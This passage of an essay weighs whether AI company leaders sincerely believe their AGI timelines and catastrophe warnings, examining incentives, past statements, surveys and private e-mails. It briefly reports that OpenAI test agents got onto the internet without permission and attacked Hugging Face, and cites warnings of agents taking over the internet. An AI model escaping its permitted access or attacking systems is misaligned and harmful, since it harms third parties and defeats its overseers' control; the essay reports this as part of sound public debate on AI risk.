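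His incentives at the time were large. According to TIME, OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year, had reportedly projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, and did not expect a profit until 2029. A company in that position needs investors who believe something very valuable is coming. OpenAI also had a reason to judge early that AGI had arrived, because its agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, would then end Microsoft's access to its models. The agreement reportedly set a profit threshold for AGI of up to $100 billion, but left the final decision to the reasonable discretion of OpenAI's board. Microsoft had the opposite interest. Its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, called categorical declarations about AGI "over the top", which may have been his honest opinion but also suited Microsoft.

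Two of Altman's later statements about superintelligence are in tension. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from June 2025, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. In September 2026 he told the journalist Alex Heath that a year earlier he had not thought AI was on a "short-term trajectory to superintelligence", but that he now thought it might be. That places his earlier view about three months after the essay.

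The two statements may be consistent if "close" meant further away than most readers would assume. In September 2024, Altman had written that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". Two thousand days from then would end in March 2030, and three thousand in December 2032. Those dates were about five to seven and a half years away when he wrote the later essay that used the word "close". He could honestly call that close on the scale of human history and afterward say it was not short-term. In that case, the essay was true as he meant it but gave many readers the wrong idea.

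He may also have changed his mind during the summer of 2025, or misremembered in 2026 what he used to think. People remember their own forecasts poorly, and a forecaster who has just been surprised may exaggerate how sceptical they used to be. Finally, one of the statements may not have matched what he believed when he made it. If so, it was more likely the essay, because that was a polished public document from a company that was raising money, while the later remark admitted that he had been wrong.

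The later remark has some support, because Altman had already described a change of mind seven months before he spoke to Heath. At a public interview in India in February 2026, he said that he expected a "faster takeoff than I originally thought", as quoted in vibecodehq's *Sam Altman*. People judge sincerity from a speaker's manner barely better than chance, so his casual tone, which the same website takes as a sign that he meant it, is a bad reason to believe him.

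Altman's surprise at the Navier–Stokes result is further evidence, though mild, that his beliefs have moved with events. He told Fortune that he had not expected such a result so soon, although his own company produced it. An executive who only wanted to impress investors could have said that OpenAI had planned it. But admitting surprise could also impress them, because it makes the achievement sound more dramatic.

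In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman expected 2026 to bring systems that could "figure out novel insights". The two Millennium Prize solutions clearly bore this out. In January 2025 he said that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. That came true for programming by about the end of the year, at least in some companies, but not for most other work.

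The deadline for Altman's forecast of AGI, January 2029, is still two years away, but some of his colleagues think AGI has already arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Altman was slightly more careful, calling Astra "very AGI-like" in an interview with Allen (*Axios interview*, 2026). In August he had said that OpenAI wasn't quite there yet but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year.

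OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Astra can lay out a circuit board, draft a tax return and improve a result about prime numbers. It can't nurse a patient or repair a roof, so whether it meets the definition depends on whether physical work counts and on how reliably it does the rest. Altman accepted a similar definition when Fortune put it to him, but warned against getting "too hung up" on what counts. The pace of change supports his point, but avoiding a precise definition also makes a forecast hard to prove wrong, and he made the remark while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

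He has conceded one error more openly. A French report, *Je pense que j'avais tort, nous avons tous été trop ambitieux*, says he admitted expecting rapid disruption once GPT-4 arrived in 2023, which did not happen. He blamed slow-moving businesses rather than the technology. That explanation may well be right, but it also lets him keep believing the technology was as good as he thought.

### Dario Amodei

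Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, usually says what his dates refer to. In August 2023 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that in "two or three years" a model might seem like a generally well-educated human, even to someone who talked to it for an hour. He added that AI might not yet be able to take over most AI research, change the economy or threaten humanity's existence at that point. He expected it to reach those thresholds at various later times, and said that a slowdown for safety reasons could delay all of them.

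This was a forecast about conversation, not AGI, though people have since quoted it as a forecast of AGI by 2025 or 2026. The forecast did well. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with a human and with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a humanlike character. They took the model for the human 73% of the time. Five minutes is much less than an hour, but models have improved a lot since then.

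His later forecasts are bolder. In early 2025 he said that AI might outsmart humans as early as 2026. After an international AI summit in Paris that February, he wrote that AI would be like a new country of highly intelligent people, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". AI has reached something like that level in mathematics within the period he gave, but not across science as a whole. Because he said only "possibly", his forecast for 2026 can't strictly be wrong.

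A year after the summit, he gave a different figure for much the same thing. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%, and said it was hard to go much higher. If he gives it a 90% chance by 2036, he can give it at most 90% by 2030. He could consistently think it was 85% likely by 2030, but "almost certainly" would then be a little strong.

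This is a small sign that he spoke more firmly to governments than to a well-informed interviewer. The comparison is imperfect because a year separates the statements, and he may have become less sure. He also told the interviewer that he was making "much weaker claims here than I believe" to keep different claims separate. In the terms used earlier, that is a reporting distortion with a plus sign, but he announced it, so it wasn't meant to mislead.

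His best-known forecast, made at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, was that AI would be "writing 90% of the code" within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in 12 months. Anthropic had just released Claude Code, a programming tool, and had announced a week earlier that it had raised $3.5 billion, so the forecast also served as advertising for the company.

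The six months ended in September 2025. If the forecast meant all code, it was badly wrong. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that companies put into use.

Amodei defended a narrower version of the forecast in October 2025. He said that AI was writing about 90% of the code for most teams at Anthropic, and that the forecast was true there and at a number of companies it works with (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*). In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a writer at the safety organisation Redwood Research doubted even this. The dispute mattered less by January 2026, when Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's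 code (Fortune, 2026). So within Anthropic the forecast was at worst a few months late, and its second part came true early.

The technology blog Daring Fireball saved Amodei's March 2025 prediction to laugh at it a year later, but concluded in *Claim Chowder* (2026) that he was wrong mainly in being too facile. That seems about right. He said "the code" without saying whose, and later chose the reading that favoured him. People who believe their forecasts do this too, as Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would predict.

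Amodei has since called the share of lines written by AI a "very weak criterion". A high share can bring a much smaller gain in productivity. If a programmer works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them writing code, an AI that takes over 90% of the writing saves 10.8 hours. The same work then takes 29.2 hours, so output per hour rises by 37%. If checking the AI's code takes six hours, the gain falls to 14%. A listener who heard "90%" and thought companies would need a tenth as many programmers was badly misled, though Amodei says he never meant that.

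The interviewer also raised a version of the own-money test, asking why Anthropic doesn't buy far more computing power if AGI is so near. Amodei answered that a company can go bankrupt if it buys for a date that turns out to be one year too early. This is a reasonable reply. Suppose a founder thinks there is a 50% chance that enormous revenue arrives in 2028, a 40% chance that it arrives in 2030 and a 10% chance that it arrives much later. If she orders enough computers for 2028, she has a 50% chance of ruining the company. A sensible order is limited by the losses the company could survive, so a cautious budget is weak evidence that she doubts her median date.

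Amodei told the podcast that in 2017, four years before Anthropic existed, he wrote a document arguing that AI progress depends mainly on computing power, data and a few other ingredients. Two years later he still thought it only about 50% likely that he was right. He worked at OpenAI then, so he had a stake in AI, but he had far less to gain than he does now. Moving from 50% to 90% as the predicted progress arrives is what an honest forecaster should do.

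### When skilled people misjudge AI with nothing to sell

Some wrong claims about AI come from people with almost no reason to mislead anyone. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%. Afterwards, they thought AI had cut the time by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer with it.

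If a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected it to take 76 minutes with AI. Afterwards they believed it had taken about 80, but it had actually taken 119. METR also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result, and both groups predicted larger time savings than the programmers had.

The programmers weren't selling AI or asked to persuade anyone, so they probably reported their beliefs with almost no distortion, yet those beliefs were wrong by about 40 percentage points. The error doesn't look much like motivated belief either, because they gained little from thinking well of the tools, though some may have enjoyed using them. More likely, waiting for an AI to write code feels easier than writing it, and people mistake less effort for less time.

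METR got different results in a follow-up that began in August 2025. Programmers from the first study took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though neither result ruled out zero effect. Many participants also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and these were probably the tasks where it helped most. METR therefore thought the new figures were unreliable and the true gain was probably larger.

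The programmers were wrong about AI's effect on their speed in early 2025 and closer to right about the tools they had a year later. The first trial is a reason to hesitate before calling Amodei or anyone else a liar for overstating how much AI speeds up work. If programmers can misjudge their own speed by that much, the staff of an AI company can sincerely misjudge their own progress, and their chief executive will hear the mistake from all of them. For the same reason, an insider's impression of working faster is poor evidence until someone times the work.

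### Shane Legg

Of the leaders discussed here, Legg has the best record of his earlier views. At the end of 2009, when he was a postdoctoral researcher in London, he wrote on his blog that his average date for roughly human-level AGI was 2028. His single most likely year was 2025, and his 90% range was 2018 to 2036. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in 2014.

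In 2023 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He repeated that figure in late 2025 for what he calls minimal AGI, an AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can. The 2009 date was an average and the later one a median, so the forecasts are not identical, but they are very close for statements made 14 years apart.

Legg published his belief before there was any money from Google, so that money can't have created it. But he had worked for an AI start-up years earlier and may already have been hoping to found one. His career could also have stopped him from moving to a later date.

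He could have kept the same date and still taken new evidence into account. Suppose that in 2009 he had spread his probability evenly between 2018 and 2038, which gives an average of 2028. If AGI had not arrived by the start of 2024, then with no other evidence his probability would have been spread evenly between 2024 and 2038, and the average would have moved to 2031. To stay at 2028, he would have had to think that progress in those years justified a date about three years earlier than that. Given how fast language models improved, that was a fair judgement. But he might also have just grown attached to the number, and his published dates can't rule this out.

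Legg's forecast isn't due yet, but it no longer looks eccentric to most AI researchers, as it did in 2009. Legg is also a clear example of a selection effect. He already expected AGI early when he started an AI company, and that was partly why he started it. Many of the people who joined him probably did so partly for the same reason.

### Yann LeCun

LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts that large language models will lead to human-level AI. As Meta's chief AI scientist, he had reasons to prefer later dates, because Meta gave away its models and governments are less likely to restrict that if they think dangerous AI is decades off. He left at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, which is developing a different kind of AI, so he now gains if investors think language models are reaching a dead end.

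People often exaggerate how late LeCun's dates are. A 2024 essay, *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s*, lists him among those who think "we have at least decades". But in October of that year he wrote on X that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, with a long tail of later dates. He said this was not very different from Altman's estimate of a few thousand days. Altman was talking about superintelligence, so they still disagreed, but by less than their reputations suggest.

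His doubts about language models pass the earlier-record test well. In 2022, more than three years before he founded AMI Labs, he published a long proposal for machines that learn how the world works, mostly from images and video, by predicting what will happen. He also kept criticising language models while his employer, Meta, spent billions of dollars on its own, called Llama. If he had only been saying what suited Meta, he would have praised Llama.

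LeCun's date for human-level AI hasn't been tested yet, but his narrower predictions have done badly. In January 2022 he argued on a podcast that no model trained only on text, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Later that year, OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly. The mathematics that language models did in 2026 is also hard to reconcile with his view that research on them was close to its limit, though he could reply that proofs are easy to check and that a robot still can't clear a table as well as a child.

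So he probably believes what he says, but he may still be biased. He has spent much of his career on one approach, and a scientist committed to an idea can judge its rivals unfairly even when money isn't a motive. Marcus's offers to bet at least suggest that he means what he says, but he has a similar problem. After nearly every AI success, he can find something that AI still does badly.

### Are the leaders out of line with everyone else?

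Company leaders give much earlier dates than AI researchers do. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Combined, their answers put the chance at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median of 2050 for AGI. Altman's date of January 2029 is ten years earlier than the date by which the panel gave AGI a 25% chance.

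There are several problems with treating those two decades as a measure of bias. One is that the questions differ. The researchers in Grace's survey gave a median of 2047 when asked about automating every task and 2116 when asked about automating every occupation, although a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. Answers that change by 69 years with the wording aren't a precise standard for judging anyone else's forecasts.

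A better comparison is with forecasters who have no shares in AI companies and are scored for accuracy. In 2024, forecasters on the sites Metaculus and Manifold gave dates of 2033 and 2032, according to *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s*. Those dates are about four years later than Altman's and about 14 years earlier than the researchers' median. If they are a fair guide, Altman's stake does not explain most of the gap between his date and the researchers'. However, people who forecast AI in their spare time may be unusually enthusiastic about it, and the sites use their own definitions.

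Leaders may also know more, because they see unreleased models months before anyone else. In Todd's comparison, their near-term forecasts were more accurate than those of the AI experts. But Altman's surprise at the Navier–Stokes result suggests that this advantage doesn't extend very far ahead. Knowing what the next model can do helps much less with a forecast for 2035 than with one for next year.

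An older idea is that people predict AI for their own lifetimes because they want to see it. The "Maes–Garreau law" holds that they tend to expect wonderful technologies just before they are likely to die. If so, a 30-year-old would tend to expect AI in about 50 years and a 70-year-old in about ten. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012), using 95 dated predictions of human-level AI since 1950. For predictors whose ages they knew, they compared the predicted date with the predictor's life expectancy. Under the law, the differences would cluster around zero, but they did not, and age did not have the expected effect.

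More than a third of the predictions instead gave a date 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were made. Such a date is close enough to make the subject important and far enough away that few people will check. Today's leaders mostly name dates one to five years ahead, so they can expect someone to check. That ought to restrain them, but they can also raise much more money in the meantime. The lifetime test is no use for judging them, because even Musk, who is 55, would expect to be alive in 2040.

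Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, but Grace later traced this result to a spreadsheet error, which they acknowledged. When her group, AI Impacts, reanalysed the predictions, people working on AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. Nearly all of those predictions date from before AGI could make anyone rich. Part of today's gap between company leaders and other researchers is therefore probably a selection effect that predates the financial incentive.

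### A grade for each person

These grades separate whether the person believes the forecast from whether an interest has probably bent that belief.

| Person | Main forecast | Result by December 2026 | Does the speaker believe it? | Has an interest bent the belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | Not due | Very probably | Little sign of it |
| LeCun | Human-level AI in several years to a decade or more, and not from language models alone | Date not due; narrower claims about language models failed | Very probably | Possibly, towards his own approach |
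| Amodei | Powerful AI possibly by 2026 or 2027; AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | First partly met; second about right for Anthropic and wrong for the industry | Probably, though "almost certainly" by 2030 may overstate it | Possibly, towards early dates |
| Altman | AGI by January 2029; superintelligence "close" in June 2025 | First not due and looking plausible; second too vague to score | Probably for AGI; doubtful for superintelligence as readers would have understood it | Cannot be told |
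| Musk | AI smarter than any one human by the end of 2025; superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027 | First failed; second not due | Probably that AI is coming soon; cannot be told for any particular year | Probably, given how often he errs in the same direction |

None of the five has made a public forecast that clearly contradicts what he believed at the time, as Blodget's ratings did. Altman's essay comes nearest, but a loose use of the word "close" would explain the discrepancy. For Musk, a better-defined forecast would help more than another bet. If he named the digital tasks he has in mind and gave a probability for each, people could at least check at the end of 2027 how accurate he was. If he suddenly became less confident when he had to write the numbers down, that would also be informative.

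## Do AI leaders believe their warnings of catastrophe?

On 12 September 2026, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing so fast since the summer that work on preventing its dangers needed time to keep up. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had got onto the internet without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models. Amodei warned that a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months (Franzen, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, 2026).

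Within hours, Musk and Altman backed Amodei's call to slow down. Altman added that OpenAI would adopt one of Amodei's proposals, giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, according to Wheatley's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within a nine-hour span, the four biggest AI labs, which rarely agree on anything, endorsed a slower pace.

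Many commentators suspected that the warnings were a trick. OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had already filed to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic filed six weeks later. In *The 'Anti-AI' Panic Is Led by...AI Companies*, Strom (2026) accused the companies of spreading fear to obtain regulation, fewer competitors and financial bailouts.

All three men probably believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. They said so years before they had these shares to sell, and the private messages that have come out since don't contradict them. They have also all acted on the belief that the world is safer if their own company builds the technology, and there is less reason to trust that belief.

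### What each motive predicts

| Alleged motive | How a warning would help | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | An AI that could kill everyone must be clever enough to run a customer's business | The companies with the most AI to sell warn the most |
| Share sales | Investors pay more for a technology that sounds world-changing | Warnings begin or peak before a sale, and don't threaten the company's growth |
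| Regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape rules to benefit themselves | New rules shut out smaller rivals | Leaders ask for rules that small companies can't afford to follow |
| Distraction | Talk of extinction crowds out complaints about plagiarism or water use | Leaders avoid discussing the harm AI does now |
| Bailouts | A government that thinks AI is vital and dangerous won't let its makers fail | Leaders ask for public money or guarantees |

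The marketing theory does not easily explain the rest of the industry. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also had a lot of AI or AI equipment to sell after ChatGPT appeared, but their chief executives mostly played the danger down. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI showing up. Amodei's main example in September also fits the theory poorly, because it was an accident at a rival company.

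The share-sale theory fits the timing a little better, since the warnings grew louder in September. But Amodei had already published another long essay on AI's dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), in January, and the attack on Hugging Face was reason enough for him to become more worried over the summer. A promise to grow more slowly is also an odd way to attract investors, though they might not have believed it. Quartz read the January essay partly as a "positioning statement", and a company can want to be known for caution as well as speed.

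A wish to distract people from more immediate problems explains little about these warnings, because Amodei's September list of dangers included cyberattacks and economic disruption, which are hardly remote. The warnings also don't seem to be bids for bailouts, since Altman didn't ask for public money in his post and Amodei didn't ask for it in the proposals he made that day.

Regulatory capture is the most common charge, and commentators on both the right and the left make it. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) argues that big companies don't need to capture the rules because they created them. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

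These companies' positions on AI laws don't fit the charge very well. In 2025 Anthropic backed SB 53, a California law whose heaviest duties apply only to AI developers with revenue above $500 million a year, a group that includes Anthropic but not its small rivals. A year earlier, OpenAI had opposed a stricter California bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train.

A confidential bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published on 16 October 2026, is more awkward for Amodei. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). It would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. It would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and it would have overridden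 some state laws. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

Most companies want light rules that are the same everywhere, and this draft looks more like an attempt to get those than to shut out rivals. But we might expect someone who thinks AI agents could take over the internet within a year to want a government that can act before the danger is imminent. So the draft is some evidence that Amodei is less alarmed in private than in public.

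It isn't strong evidence, because a bill is a bargaining document. Suppose a strict law would cut the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points but has a 10% chance of passing, while a mild one would cut it by two points and has a 40% chance. On average, proposing the mild law would cut the risk more, by 0.8 points rather than 0.5. Amodei could also sincerely fear AI and be reluctant to let this particular government decide which models to ban.

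### Do people with nothing to sell worry as much?

In October, Scott Alexander (2026) replied to the critics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as concerned, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". He isn't neutral, since he helped write *AI 2027*, which warned of catastrophe, and he wants safety-minded people to keep working at these companies.

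To support the first point, Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences. Most of them, he notes, were academics who did not work for a company. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently strip it of power, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority.

The survey matters because it shows how common the belief is among people who gain little from it. If 50 of 100 people who might run an AI company sincerely feared a catastrophe and all said so, and a fifth of the others said so for gain, then 60 would issue warnings and 50 of those warnings would be sincere. If only five sincerely feared it, there would be five sincere warnings and 19 insincere ones, so only about one warning in five would be sincere.

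Researchers who answered the survey may have been more worried than those who ignored it. In Grace's 2023 survey, 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome, depending on how the question described it. Even the lower figure is far too high for companies to have invented the fear.

Alexander also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun. In 2023 Hinton left Google to warn people about AI, putting the chance that it would destroy humanity at 10% to 50%. Bengio began campaigning the same year. Hinton had worked at Google for a decade, so he is not quite an outsider, but his warnings became louder when he gave up the job.

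Amodei said at an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That is above the 10% that many researchers would accept, but well below the 80% that Kokotajlo gives for AI killing everyone. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and now warns about AI for a living, so he has a different incentive, and people who leave over safety will tend to be the most frightened. Still, if owning part of an AI company were the main source of alarm, people who gave up their shares should be calmer than those who kept them.

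### What the leaders said before they had companies

Alexander's second argument relies on the earlier-record test, and his main example is a conversation from October 2013. Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and three others met Eliezer Yudkowsky to discuss MIRI's strategy. Yudkowsky was a researcher at MIRI who had argued for years that AI could destroy humanity.

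Amodei took the subject seriously but spent much of the conversation arguing that Yudkowsky was too worried. Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to please people by making them smile and then, once powerful enough, covers the world with smiling faces. According to MIRI's (2014) summary, Amodei found this kind of failure implausible. In the transcript, he suggested that a large fraction of "potentially world-ending AIs" would first misunderstand the world in some simpler way, and so would never become a threat. He also thought people could probably look inside an AI, see that it had a terrible plan and switch it off.

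So Alexander exaggerates when he says that the leaders were giving "the exact same warnings". Amodei became more worried later, but well before he founded Anthropic in 2021. By 2016 he had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems can go wrong by accident. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he hoped AI organisations could cooperate on safety as more of them joined in, which is close to what he proposed in September 2026.

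The other leaders' early statements are blunter. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might "avert disaster". By 2011 he was calling AI his number one risk for the century. He thought the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate. He had founded DeepMind by then, but it was a small, rather secretive company with no product to advertise.

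Musk wrote on Twitter in August 2014 that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He had invested in DeepMind but had no AI company of his own. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before he and Musk announced OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

These records rule out the simplest version of the charge, that AI leaders invented the danger to help sell shares in 2026, since their warnings date back to 2008 and 2014. There could still be a selection effect, because someone who thinks AI will be powerful enough to end the world is also more likely to think it worth founding a company to build it. That would explain why so many heads of AI companies are frightened of AI, and it wouldn't make their fear any less sincere.

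Early records also can't show how worried somebody is now. A leader who sincerely puts the risk at 5% might talk as if it were 25%, or zero, when that is useful. Altman's public statements have moved in both directions. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's sentence about the greatest threat to humanity and suggested that he might have meant jobs. Altman answered with his views on jobs. Marcus, who was also testifying, told the senators that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman hadn't said what was.

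Two weeks later, Altman signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But in an interview that November he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In September 2024 he published an essay on AI's future that didn't mention extinction. Two years after that, he agreed that AI companies needed to slow down.

Altman may have changed his mind each time, since models improved quickly and the ones in use in 2023 and 2024 mostly did what people asked. Or he may have held much the same view throughout and chosen how much of it to share. The change after 2023 doesn't fit the marketing theory, though, because he talked less about extinction as OpenAI had more to sell. If he was distorting his views in 2024, he was probably understating his fear.

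Alexander's remaining argument, that the plots would be foolish, is the weakest of the three. Telling people your product might kill them invites regulation, lawsuits and resignations. But companies do foolish things, and a leader who expected investors to conclude only that the product is powerful might not think the warning foolish. The argument does count against a plot that several rival companies would have to join and keep secret for more than ten years.

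### Private messages

Henry Blodget's e-mails showed that he privately despised shares he was recommending. If the AI leaders' warnings were a sales technique, their private messages might similarly show that they didn't believe what they were saying. Much of their early correspondence is now public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission.

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In February 2016 Musk told Altman and Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because he feared what would happen if it won.

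These messages match what both men were saying in public, but a private message is good evidence of belief only if the writer has nothing to gain from the reader. Altman's 2015 message was also a pitch for Musk's money, and because Musk had been warning about AI for almost a year, Altman had a reason to sound worried.

Altman's colleagues weren't sure about his motives. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had helped Altman start OpenAI almost two years earlier, asked him in an e-mail, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" He also asked how it connected to Altman's political goals.

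Other records are about money. In private notes from the same year, Brockman asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars. Alexander quotes an April 2026 New Yorker article in which Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, recalls a presentation to its executives. Hedley proposed that OpenAI avoid a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps by building a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley says Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win.

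That story is better evidence of Amodei's sincerity than of OpenAI's. The proposal was internal, so it could not impress customers, and it offered OpenAI no obvious commercial advantage. It also resembles what Amodei publicly asked for nine years later. Alexander adds that Amodei was anxious "to the point of paranoia" and kept insisting that OpenAI's work was too dangerous to release.

Amodei's fear may have been sincere but excessive. In February 2019, when he was a senior researcher at OpenAI, the company withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. Many outsiders called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

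No one in the messages that have become public treats the danger as a story for customers or regulators. That is mildly reassuring, but the parties to a lawsuit publish what helps their case, and most of these messages were written before any of the companies made much money. There is no comparable collection from 2026.

### Do they act as if they were afraid?

Some employees have risked their own money to warn people. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though he thought refusing could cost him about $2 million in shares. OpenAI dropped the condition after it became public. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, days before Amodei's essay appeared, and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars.

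These departures show what Kokotajlo and Coxon believe, but not whether Amodei and Altman agree. Still, people who leave in anger have a strong motive to expose hypocrisy. The best-known leavers complain that their old employers are reckless, but none has reported that the leaders privately dismiss the danger. If the warnings were a marketing campaign, someone in a position to know would probably have said so by now.

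The companies themselves have behaved less impressively. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team within a year, and Fortune reported that the team never received the promised computing power. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause training if it couldn't make a more powerful model safe enough. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors carried on.

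Musk has the widest gap between words and conduct. In March 2023, about two weeks after registering xAI as a company, he signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. A pause would have given his new company time to catch up, so the warning served his interests, but he had been worried about AI since at least 2014.

There is little sign so far of the slowdown that the leaders endorsed in September. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's remedies "relatively toothless" and found no substantive sign that Anthropic was holding back its models. The first of Amodei's three steps is the only one he committed Anthropic to taking without waiting for others. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out that carrying out the agreement would be harder than reaching it.

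Leaders who keep building AI may still believe it is dangerous. Someone who thinks that AI has a 25% chance of ending badly, and that it will arrive at the same time whatever they do, has little reason to stop alone. They will behave much like someone who thinks the danger is nonsense. Conduct is therefore a poor test of whether a leader fears AI, unless the leader could reduce the risk by acting alone. Admitting outside evaluators is a good example, because a company can do it without falling far behind. If Anthropic and OpenAI break their promise to admit them, it will be harder to believe that they are very worried.

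Altman's personal spending fits his early warnings, but it is weak evidence that he believed them. He told The New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in California that he could fly to. He was also preparing for a pandemic and a nuclear war, and none of this would be much use against a superintelligence.

Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, according to Fortune's October 2026 report on the company's share structure. If frightening the public raised the share price by 10%, a founder with $10 billion in shares would gain $1 billion, but would keep only $200 million of it after fulfilling the pledge. This makes greed a less convincing explanation for the founders' warnings, though $200 million is still a lot of money.

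The founders have arranged to keep most of the votes while giving away most of the money. They jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of directors. A trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's shares. One would expect this arrangement from people who believe AI is dangerous and that they are the right people to be in charge of it, but people who simply enjoy being in charge might do the same. Any warnings about AI in the same document would prove little, since a company selling shares has legal reasons to list everything that could go wrong.

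### Why they think they should build it

An AI leader can believe that AI might destroy the world without believing that their own company should build it. Most of Alexander's evidence supports only the claim that AI leaders sincerely believe in the danger.

The usual case for building powerful AI is that it is coming whatever any one company does, and that if careful people stay out, careless people will get there first. Supporters also argue that a careful company in the lead can do more safety research and persuade the others to behave better. Amodei calls this "a race to the top". In his September essay, he added that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments.

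In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) makes a similar argument for what he calls Plan C. If the world can't agree on a pause, the companies that care most about safety should get as far ahead as possible. They should then use their lead to make very advanced AI safe, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. He calls Plan C dangerous and would prefer a global pause.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has long admired Alexander but disagrees with him about this. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) compares Plan C with a much cruder post by an American entrepreneur who wanted his own side to win. He argues that the two differ greatly in tone but make the same argument: AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it faster than the bad guys.

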